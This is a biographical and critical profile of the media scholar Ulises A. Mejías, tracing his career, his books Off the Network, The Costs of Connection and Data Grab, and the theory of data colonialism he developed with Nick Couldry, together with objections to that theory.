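# Ulises A. Mejías: career, books and views on data colonialism and AI

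## Who is Ulises A. Mejías, and how did he become a critic of digital networks?

Ulises A. Mejías is a full professor of communication studies at SUNY Oswego, a campus of the State University of New York. He comes from Mexico City and writes about how digital technology affects social life, especially who owns the technology and who gains from it. He is known mainly for the theory of data colonialism, which he developed with the sociologist Nick Couldry. The term refers to a social order in which companies and states take data from everyday life to create wealth and control, as colonial powers took land and labour. Most of his publications print his surname as "Mejias", and some add the middle name Ali.

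### From film to social software

Mejías lived in Mexico City until he was about 18, spent a couple of years in the United States, went home, and then came back to study film in college. The Institute of International Education helped him apply to American colleges as one of 20 students it chose from Mexico each year, he recalls in SUNY Oswego's *Ulises Mejias works digitally, collectively, personally to build global ties*. Ithaca College, in upstate New York, offered him a decent financial aid package. He earned a bachelor of fine arts there in film, photography and visual arts, expecting to make documentaries, and then a master of science in organizational communication, learning and design.

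Mejías earned his doctorate at Teachers College, the education school of Columbia University. His faculty page at SUNY Oswego lists the degree as an EdD, a doctorate in education, in communication, computing and technology in education. Some accounts mistakenly call it a PhD, including a 2008 notice by the Institute of Network Cultures, a research group in Amsterdam.

His master's degree had led him towards course design, and before or early in his doctorate he was director of learning systems design at eCornell, Cornell University's online-course business. It is unclear what other work he did between Ithaca and Columbia.

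His early writing on online life was worried but hopeful. In 2005 he reported that the more hours he spent on email and blogs, the less his immediate surroundings seemed to matter. He wanted to fix this without giving up the technology. He distinguished talking *about* people from talking *with* them, and ranked an online conversation with someone above a lecture about that person to a live audience. He thought time online did no harm as long as it led back to reflection and action. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, highlighted another hopeful line on his site, downes.ca, in which Mejías wrote that people should spread the benefits of social software by focusing "not on the virtuality of social interactions, but on their reality".

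In autumn 2005, Mejías taught a graduate seminar at Teachers College on "social software", then the usual name for blogs, wikis and early social networks such as Friendster. The plan he posted, *Course Syllabus* (2005), scheduled only three in-person meetings in fifteen weeks, with everything else online. Students bookmarked what they found under a shared tag, analysed it on their own blogs, then merged the best posts into a wiki. They edited the wiki anonymously and all got the same grade for it. Each student also chose a social cause and tried to use the software to help it at a personal, a local and a global level. They could fail at this without losing marks, provided they documented the attempt well. After the course, he published an article, *Teaching Social Software with Social Software* (2006), in an online-education journal.

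He wrote his dissertation almost as openly, posting drafts on his blog, ideant. Other bloggers used them in their own writing. Alchemical Musings' *Fraternal Nearness* (2005) drew on one in discussing why professional programmers spend their nights and weekends writing more code without pay. A biographical note from the period, Turbulence's *Ulises Mejias*, mentions nominations for an EduBlog award two years in a row.

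By February 2007, Mejías's tone had become more critical. In a draft section of his dissertation, *Networked Proximity*, he used the sociologist C. Wright Mills's test for distinguishing a public from a mass, which is whether its members can turn their opinions into action, against the authorities if necessary. Mejías reasoned that if digital networks turn publics into masses, they hinder social change. He also agreed with the philosopher Albert Borgmann that online services move social habits out of their local setting and into the market, as when dating becomes online dating.

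That June he spoke at the New Network Theory conference in Amsterdam, under the title "Hyperlocality and the tyranny of nodes". His *New Network Theory Post-Conference Thoughts* (2007) is more critical than anything in the syllabus. He complained that developers, in the rush to build new services, let the functions they could program define what counted as social ("Social is what code does") and left no room to ask which parts of social life anyone should formalise, or how much. He also doubted that network statistics, which can explain why a few nodes collect most of the links, could help anyone understand what that inequality means to the rest. In 2008, by then on the faculty at Oswego, he returned to Amsterdam for three months, where he visited new-media groups. He published the results on his blog as "Conversations Below Sea Level", including an interview with Geert Lovink of the Institute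 of Network Cultures.

### *Networked Proximity*

The dissertation, *Networked Proximity: ICTs and the Mediation of Nearness* (ICTs are information and communication technologies), begins with the network's change from a way of describing social life to a model for organising it. Sociologists drew networks to describe groups that already existed, with points, or nodes, for the people and lines for the ties between them. A social media company builds the diagram first, and people then fit themselves into it.

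In the abstract, which P2P Foundation's *Networked Proximity* reprints, Mejías then says that the distance between two nodes is practically zero wherever the two people are, while the distance between a node and anything outside the network is practically infinite. He took the first half of this idea from the sociologist Manuel Castells. The second half is almost literally true, because graph theory, the mathematics of networks, defines distance as the number of links on the shortest path between two points, and by convention treats it as infinite where no path exists.

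Suppose the woman next door has no account on a platform you use. The platform may suggest a stranger in Manila who has an account as a contact tomorrow, but it will never suggest her. At first she is only missing from a list. Then people in your street start using the platform for lost-cat notices, parties and complaints to the council, and she misses all of it. Nobody decided to leave her out, but after a year or so the neighbours think of "the street" as the people in the group. Eventually someone will tell her the obvious remedy is to open an account.

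Mejías uses the term nodocentrism for this tendency to treat only what is connected to a network as real or valuable. He argues that, on this view, people and things outside a network can gain value only by joining it, as the advice to open an account illustrates. Progress comes to mean connection, and people learn to think of themselves as nodes.

Mejías had earlier worried that life online makes people neglect what is near. He now held that the network is neither anti-social nor anti-local, since it thrives on making ties and links next-door neighbours as readily as strangers on another continent. If the woman next door had signed up, she might have heard from her neighbours more than ever, but without an account she is left out even though she lives nearby.

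In a later article in the *Fibreculture Journal*, Mejías (2012) points out that search results omit whatever the search engine has not indexed, and that friend lists omit anyone without an account. His complaint is political and concerns who gets included. He says he is not accusing search results or friend lists of giving a false image of the world.

Mejías also coined the word "paranodal" for the social space between a network's nodes, which the network does not register. This space is blank on a diagram, but he insists that it is full of people. He also includes broken links, places with no signal, pirate radio stations, public squares without surveillance cameras, computer viruses, people whom an algorithm excludes, and activists who avoid social media. Someone who uses email but not Facebook is a participant in the first network and a paranode to the second. I think most readers will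 find the list too broad for his political argument. He values the paranodal as the place from which people can refuse the network, but a villager with no signal has not refused it and may want a phone mast.

Anne Helmond, a new-media researcher who reported on the Amsterdam talk in *New Network Theory* (2007), raised a different objection. She argued that there are no paranodes without nodes, so resistance to the network may be possible only within it. Mejías had already partly addressed this in the talk, where he described the paranodal as a site where people can say no to the network while still being related to it.

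Downes, who had liked the earlier work, recommended the finished dissertation as airplane reading but called its thesis "somewhat audacious" and said he would want to assess it before accepting it. He did not elaborate, but his reservation is fair. It is nearly a truism that software displays only what is in its database. But the claim that people come to regard everything else as unreal is about their habits of mind, so establishing it would require studying the people as well as the software.

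### *Off the Network*

Mejías drew on the thesis for a 2010 article in the journal *New Media & Society*, an early version of the second chapter of his first book. In it he asked whether social network services produce publics or masses. He argued that users gain freedom of action, while the companies gain power to restrict it by choosing the features. According to Online Journalism Blog's *Research* (2010), he stressed that he wanted people to understand networks better, not to reject them. A reader of the blog asked who, apart from academics and students, reads such papers. The blogger, Paul Bradshaw, replied that nobody does, which was why he was putting this one into plainer language.

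The University of Minnesota Press published the book, *Off the Network* (2013), in paperback and in a free electronic edition. The timing was lucky because newspapers were full of stories about the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme. In his announcement, *Just out* (2013), Mejías admitted that despite his outrage he felt unable to stop "voluntarily contributing to the invasion of my own privacy". The nine chapters fall into three parts. "Thinking the Network" covers the privatisation of social life and the network as a method of organising the world. "Unthinking the Network" covers strategies of disruption. The short last part, "Intensifying the Network", covers action outside networks and the limits of technology as a means of liberation.

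The dissertation focused on what a network leaves out, while the book gives more room to what a network does to the people inside it. In the 2012 article, which shares material with the book, Mejías argues that the many-to-many exchange that was supposed to replace one-to-many broadcasting now passes through a many-to-one stage. He calls the result a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, because millions of people produce posts and videos and only a handful of companies, such as Facebook and Google, take them. He illustrates this with a protest against YouTube, which had removed a series of parodies that put new subtitles on a film scene of Hitler raging in his bunker. The parodists responded by posting another parody on YouTube, in which a general suggests moving to a rival site and Hitler shouts that nobody uses those.

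From this he draws his central claim, that digital networks increase participation and inequality at the same time. He argues that companies turn unpaid social activity into something they can sell, that they replace public spaces with private ones whose terms of use let them silence anyone they like, and that the same platforms help governments find dissenters. He compares this with the economist Andre Gunder Frank's argument that poor countries are poor because capitalism has included them, not because it has left them out. He makes a similar argument in his later work on colonialism.

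The evidence for the claim is strong on surveillance, where Mejías names companies that sell filtering and monitoring equipment and the governments that buy it, but weak on economic inequality. He cites a 2010 survey in which 87 per cent of Latinos and African Americans owned a mobile phone, against 80 per cent of white Americans, alongside a 77 per cent fall in the median wealth of African Americans since 2007. The housing crash happened in those years. The figures support his cautious conclusion that access to technology does not by itself bring equality, but they are not evidence that phones or networks made anyone poorer.

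Egypt is the best-known case in the book. During the uprising of January 2011, Hosni Mubarak's government shut down the internet, and Vodafone complied with an order to cut off mobile phones. Western journalists had been calling the Arab revolts "Twitter revolutions". But according to Mejías, as summarised by the Milwaukee weekly Shepherd Express, the Egyptian revolt gained traction only after the shutdown, when people had to mobilise by other means. The case proves his point that whoever controls a network can switch it off, so a movement must be able to survive a shutdown to succeed. It is weaker support for the idea that protesters never needed the network, because the protests had begun before the shutdown and some of the organisers had used Facebook to call people out.

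Individuals achieve little by leaving a network on their own. *Desmantelando la red*, a selection from the book, which a Mexican cultural centre published in Spanish, opens with the online "suicide" of some 33,000 people on 31 May 2010, the day campaigners had urged users to quit Facebook. The press found the number trivial. Mejías recommends opposing networks from inside and outside at once. In the 2012 article he lists obstructing and disassembling privately owned networks, leaking information, even circulating misinformation, and what he calls intensification, which means carrying action that begins on one kind of network into others, including offline ones.

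*Ulises Ali Mejias, Off the Network* (Guha, 2017) is a review of the book published four years later in the *International Journal of Communication*. Pallavi Guha, writing just after Donald Trump's election, thought there could be no better time to read it. She praises its theoretical analysis, its attention to offline networks, and its use of real people's lives, including those of Egyptian and Syrian activists and a man in Chennai who works for a team in New York. She says Mejías leaves out the news industry, whose business the commercial internet had upended, and the mixed media systems in which most activists work. She also asks how realistic it is to disrupt the network without disrupting people's lives, and notes that he does not address the ethics of doing so. The ethical criticism is hard to dismiss because Mejías was willing to contemplate misinformation in 2012, and his own confession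 about privacy makes the question of feasibility hard to dismiss too.

Guha disagrees completely with Mejías about Wikipedia, which he had given as an example of how networks subdue dissent. She replies that its editing events have made room for marginalised people and their knowledge. This disagreement matters more than her review suggests, because Mejías blames exclusion on both the form of the network and its corporate owners. Facebook combines the two, whereas Wikipedia belongs to a non-profit foundation and sells no advertising. If Wikipedia still suppresses dissent, the form is at fault and a change of owner would not fix it. If Guha is right, the owners matter more, and Mejías has mostly focused on them since.

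## What has he done at SUNY Oswego and internationally?

Mejías began applying for academic jobs in 2007. One of the openings was at SUNY Oswego, where he has worked ever since. He wanted to join a communication studies department because he found the field flexible and open to other disciplines. In his SUNY Oswego profile, he recalls that the college hired him to cover everything to do with new media and let him design his own courses. He created "Social Networks and the Web", "Technology and Culture" and "Video Game Theory and Analysis", and still taught all three regularly at the time of the profile. The profile probably dates from 2016, since he mentions in it that he is finishing an article that came out in 2017.

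### Teaching integrated media

In 2011 Mejías and colleagues in computer science, art and the dean's office started a graduate certificate in integrated media, which he later ran. It is based on the idea that the internet has mixed radio, television and print into one hybrid medium. Students study how people use each older medium alone, and then what they can make by combining them. They learn to write for the web, produce audio and video, and work out why some things go viral.

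One of the largest parts of the certificate is collecting, visualising and analysing data from online social networks. The aim is to get an idea to as many people as possible and persuade them to pass it on. For instance, a student promoting a river clean-up might chart who reposts whom in local discussions, find the few accounts that connect otherwise separate groups, and contact their owners first.

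The subject is surprising for Mejías, who wrote *Off the Network*. In 2007 he doubted that statistics about well-connected nodes could explain what inequality in a network means for everyone else, and he was now teaching students to exploit that inequality. But he had never told people to give up networks, and his 2005 seminar had already asked students to use social software for a cause. The source of the data is a harder problem. Students can map a network only because a company has recorded what its users do, a practice he would soon call colonial.

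His promotions are hard to date. Internet Policy Review's undated author page, *Ulises A. Mejias*, lists him as an associate professor. By 2022 he was a full professor, according to his biography for Biennale Warszawa, an arts festival in Poland. In spring 2026 he was scheduled to teach four online courses at SUNY Oswego: "Data and Society", "Science, Technology & Media", and two in which students complete a thesis or final project. None of the three courses he started with was on that term's schedule.

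### The Institute for Global Engagement

Mejías, once an international student himself, joined Oswego's Institute for Global Engagement soon after it began and later became its director. The institute is a network of staff and students who try to make the campus more international. Its members help lecturers rework their courses, support visiting scholars and foreign students, hold events, and mentor students who apply for Fulbright grants to study or teach abroad.

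More than 20 per cent of Oswego's students studied abroad, over twice the national average, according to CONAHEC's *International Education Week Finds SUNY Oswego Thinking Globally for All Students*. To reach the nearly 80 per cent who did not, the provost, Lorrie Clemo, authorised the institute under Mejías to create a series of awards for lecturers who made their courses more international.

The institute also began to devote each year's events to one country. The first was Brazil, probably in autumn 2016, and Mejías gave much of the credit to the institute's cultural committee. During a later year on Korea, the institute appointed its first faculty fellow, the sociologist Evelyn Clark, to work closely with Mejías. She was to plan lecture series, place visiting speakers in classes and help with grant applications. Announcing her appointment, Joshua McKeown, the associate provost for international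 education, wrote that the institute had organised more than 30 events in the previous academic year and reached hundreds of students. Mejías also started a podcast on current issues and a blog about studying abroad.

It is unclear exactly when he became director. SUNY Oswego's undated *Institute for Global Engagement Committees*, which probably predates his appointment, lists him only as a committee chair. He was director by the time of the 2016 profile, and the Warsaw festival still called him director in 2022. But McKeown chaired the institute in 2023–24, and SUNY Oswego's published membership list for that year does not include Mejías. He probably stepped down in 2022 or 2023, though he may have done so earlier if the festival was using an old biography.

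### Russia, India and the Fulbright roster

Mejías taught in India during a sabbatical, and by 2016 he had taught in St Petersburg for three summers in a row. He and Nikolai Vokuev, whom he describes as one of his students in Russia, wrote *Disinformation and the Media*, an essay on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. *Media, Culture & Society* published it in 2017.

Mejías and Vokuev trace disinformation practices through the shift from broadcasting to newer media. They argue that the internet has given political actors more power to create disinformation. Propaganda used to come from a media monopoly with state support, but on social media ordinary citizens also make up false stories or pass them on. In doing so, Mejías and Vokuev argue, citizens take part in "their own disenfranchisement".

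This takes up the question of publics and masses from his dissertation but gives a different answer. In the dissertation, people in a mass could not turn their opinions into action, whereas here they are very active and their activity harms them. It is easy to show that people spread false stories, but harder to show that they lose political power by doing so, because many of them may have had little to begin with. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his 2012 article, in which he included circulating misinformation among the ways to resist privately owned networks. If false stories disenfranchise the people who spread them in Russia and Ukraine, an activist who spreads them against Facebook needs a reason to expect a better result.

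In 2021 Mejías became a Fulbright Specialist, joining a roster of American academics and professionals for a term that ran until 2025. The programme, run by the US State Department with the organisation World Learning, helps pay for specialists to make short visits to institutions abroad that request their expertise. In SUNY Oswego's *Communication studies professor named Fulbright Specialist*, he said he hoped to start a conversation between richer and poorer parts of the world about constant data mining, and to help his hosts make their curricula "more critical, equitable and inclusive".

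It is unclear whether he made any visits under the scheme, since a place on the roster does not guarantee an invitation. He did speak abroad during those years, for example at Üsküdar University's *Digital Inequality & Data Colonialism Symposium* in Istanbul in May 2024, but his biography for the event mentions Fulbright only as one of his distinctions. Much of his international work did not need Fulbright money. In 2021, he gave keynotes for universities in Brazil and France, addressed activist groups in Bangladesh and Canada, and was invited to submit written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee on freedom of expression online. At other times, he has had a two-month residency at the Bern University of Applied Sciences and fellowships at the University of Amsterdam's business school and an institute of linguistics in St Petersburg.

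### The Chancellor's Award

In 2023 Mejías received the SUNY Chancellor's Award for Excellence in Scholarship and Creative Activities. The Chancellor's Awards are SUNY's highest awards for excellence, and he was one of four Oswego employees to receive one that year, according to SUNY Oswego's *Eight Receive 2023 SUNY Chancellor's Award for Excellence*.

His nominators mainly praised *The Costs of Connection*, his 2019 book with Couldry. Clarice Marinho Martins, a professor at the Catholic University of Pernambuco in Brazil, called it one of the most insightful and widely acclaimed books in social theory. She also counted more than 2,000 citations of his work, over 500 of them to one article on data colonialism he wrote with Couldry. Jessica Reeher, who chaired his department, pointed to his steady output over more than 20 years and the rising standing of the journals that publish him. Lisa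 Glidden, a political scientist at Oswego, thought his research had improved his courses and his work at the institute.

Nominators want their candidate to win, so their praise is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from Christopher Chagnon, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Helsinki, who changed his PhD topic to data colonialism in the global South after reading the book. At the time, he had just returned from starting fieldwork in Zambia, where local experts told him they knew of no earlier research of its kind in the country. Mejías had hoped the book would be used this way. He told Jeba Humayra Prithwi (2025), in *Q&A with Ulises A. Mejias, co-author of Data Grab*, that he and Couldry had set out to build a broad framework and left the detailed case studies to researchers who know particular places.

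When it announced the award, SUNY Oswego described much of his work as concerning how much access large international organisations have to private data, and how individuals can keep their information as private as possible. That description understates his critique, because he objects to the inequality between those who take data and those who supply it, which stricter privacy settings would do little to change.

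### Tierra Común

Mejías also co-founded two networks that oppose data colonialism. The first, Tierra Común ("common earth"), grew out of a talk that he and Couldry gave in Mexico City in November 2019. In *Tierra Común interview*, by Silas Scott for the London School of Economics, Couldry recalls telling their host, the researcher Paola Ricaurte, that he would like to give more talks in Latin America. She replied that it would not be easy because none of them could afford to fly within the region. That evening they thought of a website that would record local events so that people could follow them without flying. They were going to call it Tierras Nuevas ("new lands"), but decided that this sounded too colonial.

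Couldry began work on the site with a web developer in late March 2020, with funding from his university. Couldry says the idea came out of his conversation with Ricaurte and that Mejías joined to support it. "Co-founder" is a fair description of Mejías, but he does not seem to have initiated the network.

The members soon debated whether to use Twitter, which some found essential and others could not stand. *Off the Network* had dealt with a similar problem. Couldry thought that resistance movements have always had to use whatever tools were available, and that people who leave a platform need others to help them deal with the consequences. Mejías had likewise concluded that people achieve little by leaving on their own.

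The network's main publication is *Resisting Data Colonialism* (Acevedo, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023), a free book from the Institute of Network Cultures. A small group of members wrote and edited it over a year of online meetings. Couldry wrote the introduction and Ricaurte the closing call to action, but Mejías is not a listed author. The book has five chapters on the theory and nine case studies of resistance from across the Americas, and it ends with ten ways to resist and a lexicon.

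The cases vary widely in how closely they fit the title. One is about a campaign against surveillance in Recife, Brazil, and another is about a US classroom that explored alternatives to automatic licence-plate readers, and both clearly concern the taking of data. A third is about opposition to mining, an older kind of extraction, in Chiapas, southern Mexico. Including it makes sense if old and new colonialism are one continuous process, as the contributors believe, but it will not help a sceptic see how the new kind differs from the old.

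In March 2022, Tierra Común held an online discussion with a Stanford University laboratory about gaps in the languages that digital technology serves (Stanford PACS, *Decolonizing Data, One Language at a Time*). It later helped organise a Mexico City workshop on data justice, which the Latin American digital-rights group Derechos Digitales (2023) reported on.

The network is still active, though much less busy than it was. It held its first six numbered events between June 2020 and August 2022. The seventh, in June 2025, was about an audiobook on data colonialism, and the network had not held an eighth by April 2026.

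### The Non-Aligned Technologies Movement

The second network takes its name from the Non-Aligned Movement, in which countries such as Yugoslavia, India and Egypt tried to stay independent of both the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In 2020, Mejías wrote an op-ed about a version of the movement for technology. Juan Ortiz Freuler, a doctoral researcher at the University of Southern California who helped to start the resulting network, describes it in *Re-networking digital infrastructure* (2025) as an active research collective. He says some members study how the governments of poorer countries could regain control of their digital infrastructure and data, while others look to unions, cooperatives and civil society groups as an alternative to governments or a way of coordinating them.

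Its most visible product is a newsletter. Posts on home.social, part of the social network Mastodon, link to issues 15 and 16, whose subjects include AI in Brazil and whether the European Union might move towards non-alignment.

In August 2026, however, Mejías told İLKE Vakfı, a Turkish foundation, that the world needs "the establishment of a 'Non-Aligned Technology Movement'". One already exists, but it is a research collective with a newsletter, and he presumably meant an alliance on the scale of the Cold War original. He also said in the interview that sovereignty is a Western idea that promises a complete autonomy no country can have, and that the answer lies in public governance of technology. Ortiz Freuler agrees that states cannot do this alone, but treats sovereignty as critical to the whole debate and would give a government deciding whether to build its own data centres more encouragement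 than Mejías would.

### Board roles

Mejías is on the board of Humanities New York, which funds public humanities programmes across the state and is an affiliate of the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. Humanities New York's *Our Board* lists him as second vice chair but gives his old rank of associate professor, so it is probably several years out of date.

He has also been on the advisory board of the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school in Washington. The centre is a think tank that studies how government and corporate surveillance affects democracy, especially for historically marginalised communities, according to Georgetown Law's *The Center on Privacy & Technology*. He held both positions in late 2025, when Prithwi interviewed him, but his Oswego page for spring 2026 lists only the first. It is unclear whether he still held either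 in late 2026.

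## How did he and Nick Couldry develop the theory of data colonialism?

Nick Couldry grew up in London and became known as a media sociologist at the London School of Economics. He is now an emeritus professor and research fellow there, according to Stephanie Abdalla's podcast interview *How has colonialism evolved under big tech?* He met Mejías at a conference in 2011, and a few years later they decided to write something together.

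Mejías and Couldry give different accounts of how the idea began. Mejías told Prithwi that it came to him while he was reading the Requerimiento, the legal text that Spanish conquerors read to Indigenous peoples, in a language they did not know, before seizing their land. It reminded him of the terms of use that people accept when they install an app. He was just starting to work with Couldry, who saw the idea's potential as soon as he heard the comparison.

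In Cristaldi's *Decolonising data in the age of data colonialism* (2024), Couldry recalls that he and Mejías had planned a critical book on datafication, which turns previously unrecorded activities into data that companies can analyse and sell. A few months into the project, in April 2016, they each realised at the same time that they were looking at a new stage of colonialism.

Both could be right if Mejías found the Requerimiento and the larger claim grew out of their conversations. The dates fit Couldry's version fairly well. According to a note in their 2021 article, the work began in January 2016. In his SUNY Oswego profile, probably from that year, Mejías says he has just begun a book with Couldry but does not mention colonialism.

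Mejías and Couldry say in *Data Grab* (2024), their second book, that they have contributed equally from the start and rotate the order of their names to show it. Some parts of the theory still seem to have come from one of them. In *Interview with Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias by Teresa Numerico* (2022), they describe platforms as a monopsony, an argument Mejías had published alone in 2012. Their "four X" model comes from video games, a subject Mejías teaches a course on. Couldry had been thinking about datafication since about 2011, when he noticed in his fieldwork that community groups increasingly relied on data analytics to present their stories online.

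### What is taken, by whom and on what terms

In the preface to *The Costs of Connection*, their first book, Couldry and Mejías define "data" narrowly, as information from people's lives that someone else stores in order to profit from it. A shopping list typed into Google's note-taking app is data in this sense, and so is anything Google's algorithms find by comparing everyone's lists, but a list on a scrap of paper is not. One person's record is worth almost nothing until a company can combine it with other people's, so companies have built systems that collect data continuously.

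By this definition, records that nobody means to profit from are not data, which helps explain why Mejías can insist that he is not "anti-data". He and Couldry therefore blame owners and their motives, whereas in *Off the Network* Mejías had also blamed the form of the network. The definition fits governments less well, because they often want data for control rather than profit, but he now counts them among those who take data.

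He and Couldry use the term "social quantification sector" for all the companies and state bodies, large and small, that turn social life into data. In 2019 they described it as an industry that included makers of phones and internet-connected fridges, platforms such as Facebook and Alibaba, brokers such as Acxiom that trade in personal records, and businesses such as Netflix and Uber that depend on processing such records. *Data Grab* gives the less familiar example of Lasso, an American firm that helps marketers reach groups of people selected by diagnosis, medication and insurance data.

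By October 2025 Mejías was including government institutions in the theory. He told Prithwi that colonialism had always been a partnership between states and companies, as with Britain's East India Company, and that state contracts and subsidies had helped Elon Musk's businesses grow.

Mejías and Couldry say that data is taken inside a "data territory", a digital platform seen as a bounded space whose owner sets the rules and collects data from everyone inside. Mejías compares the terms of service to a constitution, except that the owner writes the rules into software, so users cannot break most of them. He and Couldry give little weight to users' consent. They told Anna D'Alton in 2024 that the European Union's data protection law depends on consent, which companies often obtain through market pressure.

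*Data Grab* compares the Requerimiento, a Spanish text from 1513, with early terms for Google's Chrome browser. The Requerimiento threatened those who did not submit with war, enslavement and the loss of their goods. One chief of the Cenú people insisted on an explanation and, once he understood it, said that a pope who gave away land that was not his must be drunk, and that a king who accepted it must be mad. The Chrome terms gave Google a perpetual, irrevocable licence to anything users posted through its services. Mejías and Couldry say that Google will not enslave anyone, but they argue that in both cases people cannot understand the terms until it is too late.

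Chrome's terms are a poor example. They date them to 2007, but Google released the browser in September 2008 and dropped the clause within days because users had read it and complained. The clause also covered what people chose to post, while most of the theory is about what companies record as people go about their lives. Google's privacy policy of July 2023, also in the book, is a better example. It reserved the right to train AI models on publicly available information, so it could apply to someone who had never accepted any terms from Google, much as a grant made in Rome applied to the Cenú.

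### The four X's

In strategy games such as *Sid Meier's Colonization* (1994), the player explores, expands, exploits and exterminates. Mejías and Couldry think these four verbs also sum up what European empires did, and they apply them to technology companies.

For example, a man might install a free running app and accept its terms without reading them. The company explores by looking for parts of his life that nobody has recorded yet, starting with his route and pulse. It expands by asking for data on his sleep, meals and contacts, and by persuading his running club to arrange its meetings through the app. It exploits him by using his data to show him advertisements for knee supports, and by combining it with data from millions of other runners to predict who will fall ill. The company can sell this prediction to an insurer. He never sees it, though it may raise his premium.

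Nobody dies in the fourth step, but the alternatives to the app disappear. The club's telephone list is years out of date, and a small paid app that kept no records has closed because it could not compete with a free one. If he deletes the app now, he will not know where the club is meeting on Sunday.

Mejías and Couldry compare this with British machine-made cloth, which ruined weavers in India, and with a 1763 instruction to the governor of Quebec not to approve manufactures that might harm Britain. They concede that the picture is "more complex" here than in the first three steps, and it is certainly weaker. They use "exterminate" both for the killing of Indigenous people in the Americas, whose number they put at 175 million, and for a company driving out its rivals, which competition law can deal with without any reference to empire. Their example of Myanmar, where many critics hold that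 Facebook helped hatred to spread during genocidal violence, is closer to the word's ordinary meaning.

### Why call it colonialism?

Nick Srnicek had already described much of this as platform capitalism, and Shoshana Zuboff had described it as surveillance capitalism. Couldry and Mejías accept much of both accounts, but they reply in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021) that capitalism itself grew out of colonialism, which supplied the resources for industry. They cite the historian Sven Beckert, who found that employers first achieved all-encompassing control of workers on the cotton plantations of the American South. They argue that if colonial taking made industrial capitalism possible, the taking of data may now be preparing another stage of capitalism.

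Mejías and Couldry's choice of the term "data colonialism" over Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism" affects the remedy. They read Zuboff as describing a recent American deviation that governments could rein in. They see a five-century-old practice that extends well beyond social media into logistics, farming and the workplace, so they argue that reforming a few companies would not end it. They also expect the harm to fall hardest on those whom colonialism harmed before. Mejías gives the example of gig workers in rich countries, many of them migrants who cannot get formal jobs and whose pay an algorithm can push down.

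Mejías and Couldry insist that "colonialism" is not a metaphor. They list six similarities between historical colonialism and data colonialism, among them that both treat a resource as free for the taking, that states and companies take it together, and that both justify the taking with a story about progress. That story used to be about Christian salvation and is now about convenience, connection and artificial intelligence. They say the two also differ, in that data colonialism involves less physical violence and has two centres of power, the United States and China.

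The biggest problem for the literal claim is that data, unlike land, is what economists call non-rival, so one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. A farmer whose field the Spanish seized no longer had it, whereas the runner still has his route after the app has copied it. Mejías and Couldry acknowledge this and answer that extraction is only the first step in building a new social order. That answer is reasonable, but it changes the nature of the injury. The runner has lost power over what others can do with knowledge about him, and "dispossession" is an odd word for that unless the knowledge was his property to begin with.

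The media scholars María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord objected in 2019 that the methods of datafication are not colonialist, because they lack colonialism's physical brutality. Couldry and Mejías reply that colonialism's methods always varied, but its function, to extract and dispossess, stayed the same. They told Numerico that using Facebook obviously does not make anyone the same as a slave on a plantation, but pointed to low-paid workers in the Philippines who watch traumatising videos so that others do not have to. Defining colonialism by its function answers the objection, but the definition also covers many landlords and monopolists whom nobody calls colonisers. Couldry and Mejías therefore have to rely on scale and the link with earlier empires to set data colonialism apart.

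### From article to popular book

They first presented the work at a conference in Colombia in July 2017. Their 14-page article, "Data Colonialism: Rethinking Big Data's Relation to the Contemporary Subject", gave the core argument. It was published online in *Television & New Media* in 2018 and in print in 2019, in a special issue on big data from the South.

Stanford University Press published *The Costs of Connection*, a 352-page book, in August 2019. It covers the history of colonialism, the growth of the data industry and the place of China, and adds an argument about freedom. Couldry and Mejías hold that a person needs a minimal space of the self, free from outside interference, and that continuous tracking is incompatible with it. One of their examples is the Irish novelist Sally Rooney, who kept fainting because she forgot to drink and installed an app to remind her. She wrote that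 she had contracted out an essential function of her body to a piece of software.

Penguin then asked them for a version for general readers, and they wrote *Data Grab* between June 2022 and June 2023. Penguin's WH Allen imprint published it in Britain in February 2024, and the University of Chicago Press edition followed in March. It retells the argument with more stories, gives more space to AI and to how companies justify themselves, and ends with a "playbook" for resistance. The playbook's approach, taken from Latin American activists, is to work within, against and beyond the system at once. Within the system, for example, voters can press for regulation and employees can object to their companies' projects. Mejías says that readers in rich countries tend to ask for a simple list of things to do, while those in the Global South, the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries, are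 more willing to accept that there may not be one.

*The Costs of Connection* has appeared in Italian, with launch events in Rome and Turin in 2022, and in Turkish, with a launch in Istanbul in May 2024. *Data Grab* has a German edition, *Datenraub*, and a Korean one. On 1 November 2026, the books section of the Argentine newspaper Perfil ran part of *Data Grab*'s introduction in Spanish under the title *Colonialismo de datos*. The excerpt presumably came from a Spanish edition, but the publisher is unclear.

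In late 2025 Mejías was also co-editing a handbook of critical data studies, the field that examines who gains and who loses from data collection. It is unclear whether the handbook has come out.

### Did they found the concept?

Couldry and Mejías's own 2021 survey of forerunners is the best evidence against the claim, on Penguin's page for *Data Grab*, that they are "founders of the concept of data colonialism". Lilly Irani and colleagues wrote about "postcolonial computing" in 2010, and the Italian philosopher Roberto Casati published a book against "digital colonialism" in 2013. Jim Thatcher, David O'Sullivan and Dillon Mahmoudi used the phrase "data colonialism" in the title of a 2016 article, which Couldry and Mejías cite in the preface to their first book.

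The wider idea is older than their theory. From the late 1960s, the American media scholar Herbert Schiller argued that US power over communications kept newly independent countries dependent. In *An intellectual history of digital colonialism* (2025), Toussaint Nothias reviews such precedents and shows that digital rights activists from the Global South had been developing and popularising these ideas for a decade. He thinks this helps explain why scholars in different fields arrived at similar frameworks at the same time. It may also help explain why Mejías and Couldry had the same idea in April 2016 while on different continents.

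Couldry and Mejías can claim a particular version of the idea. Thatcher and his colleagues offered "data colonialism" as a metaphor. Michael Kwet, who writes about "digital colonialism", treats American technology companies in southern Africa as a continuation of older economic imperialism. Couldry and Mejías say that taking data is itself a new kind of colonial seizure, and that it can happen anywhere, including in countries that once had empires. They accurately call this the most ambitious causal claim of the group, but that ambition also makes it the hardest to establish.

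### Objections to the theory

Decolonial scholars argue that colonial hierarchies of power and knowledge have outlived formal independence, and they try to undo them. One objection from this field is that decolonial thought is a recurring theme in Couldry and Mejías's theory but not central to it. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, whom they often cite, used "coloniality" for the lasting effects of Europe's belief that its own view of the world was the objective one. Their theory, by contrast, is mainly about the extraction of a resource. A liberal could accept all of it and ask only for stricter privacy laws, and a nationalist could accept it and ask for state control of data, without either having to question European claims to knowledge.

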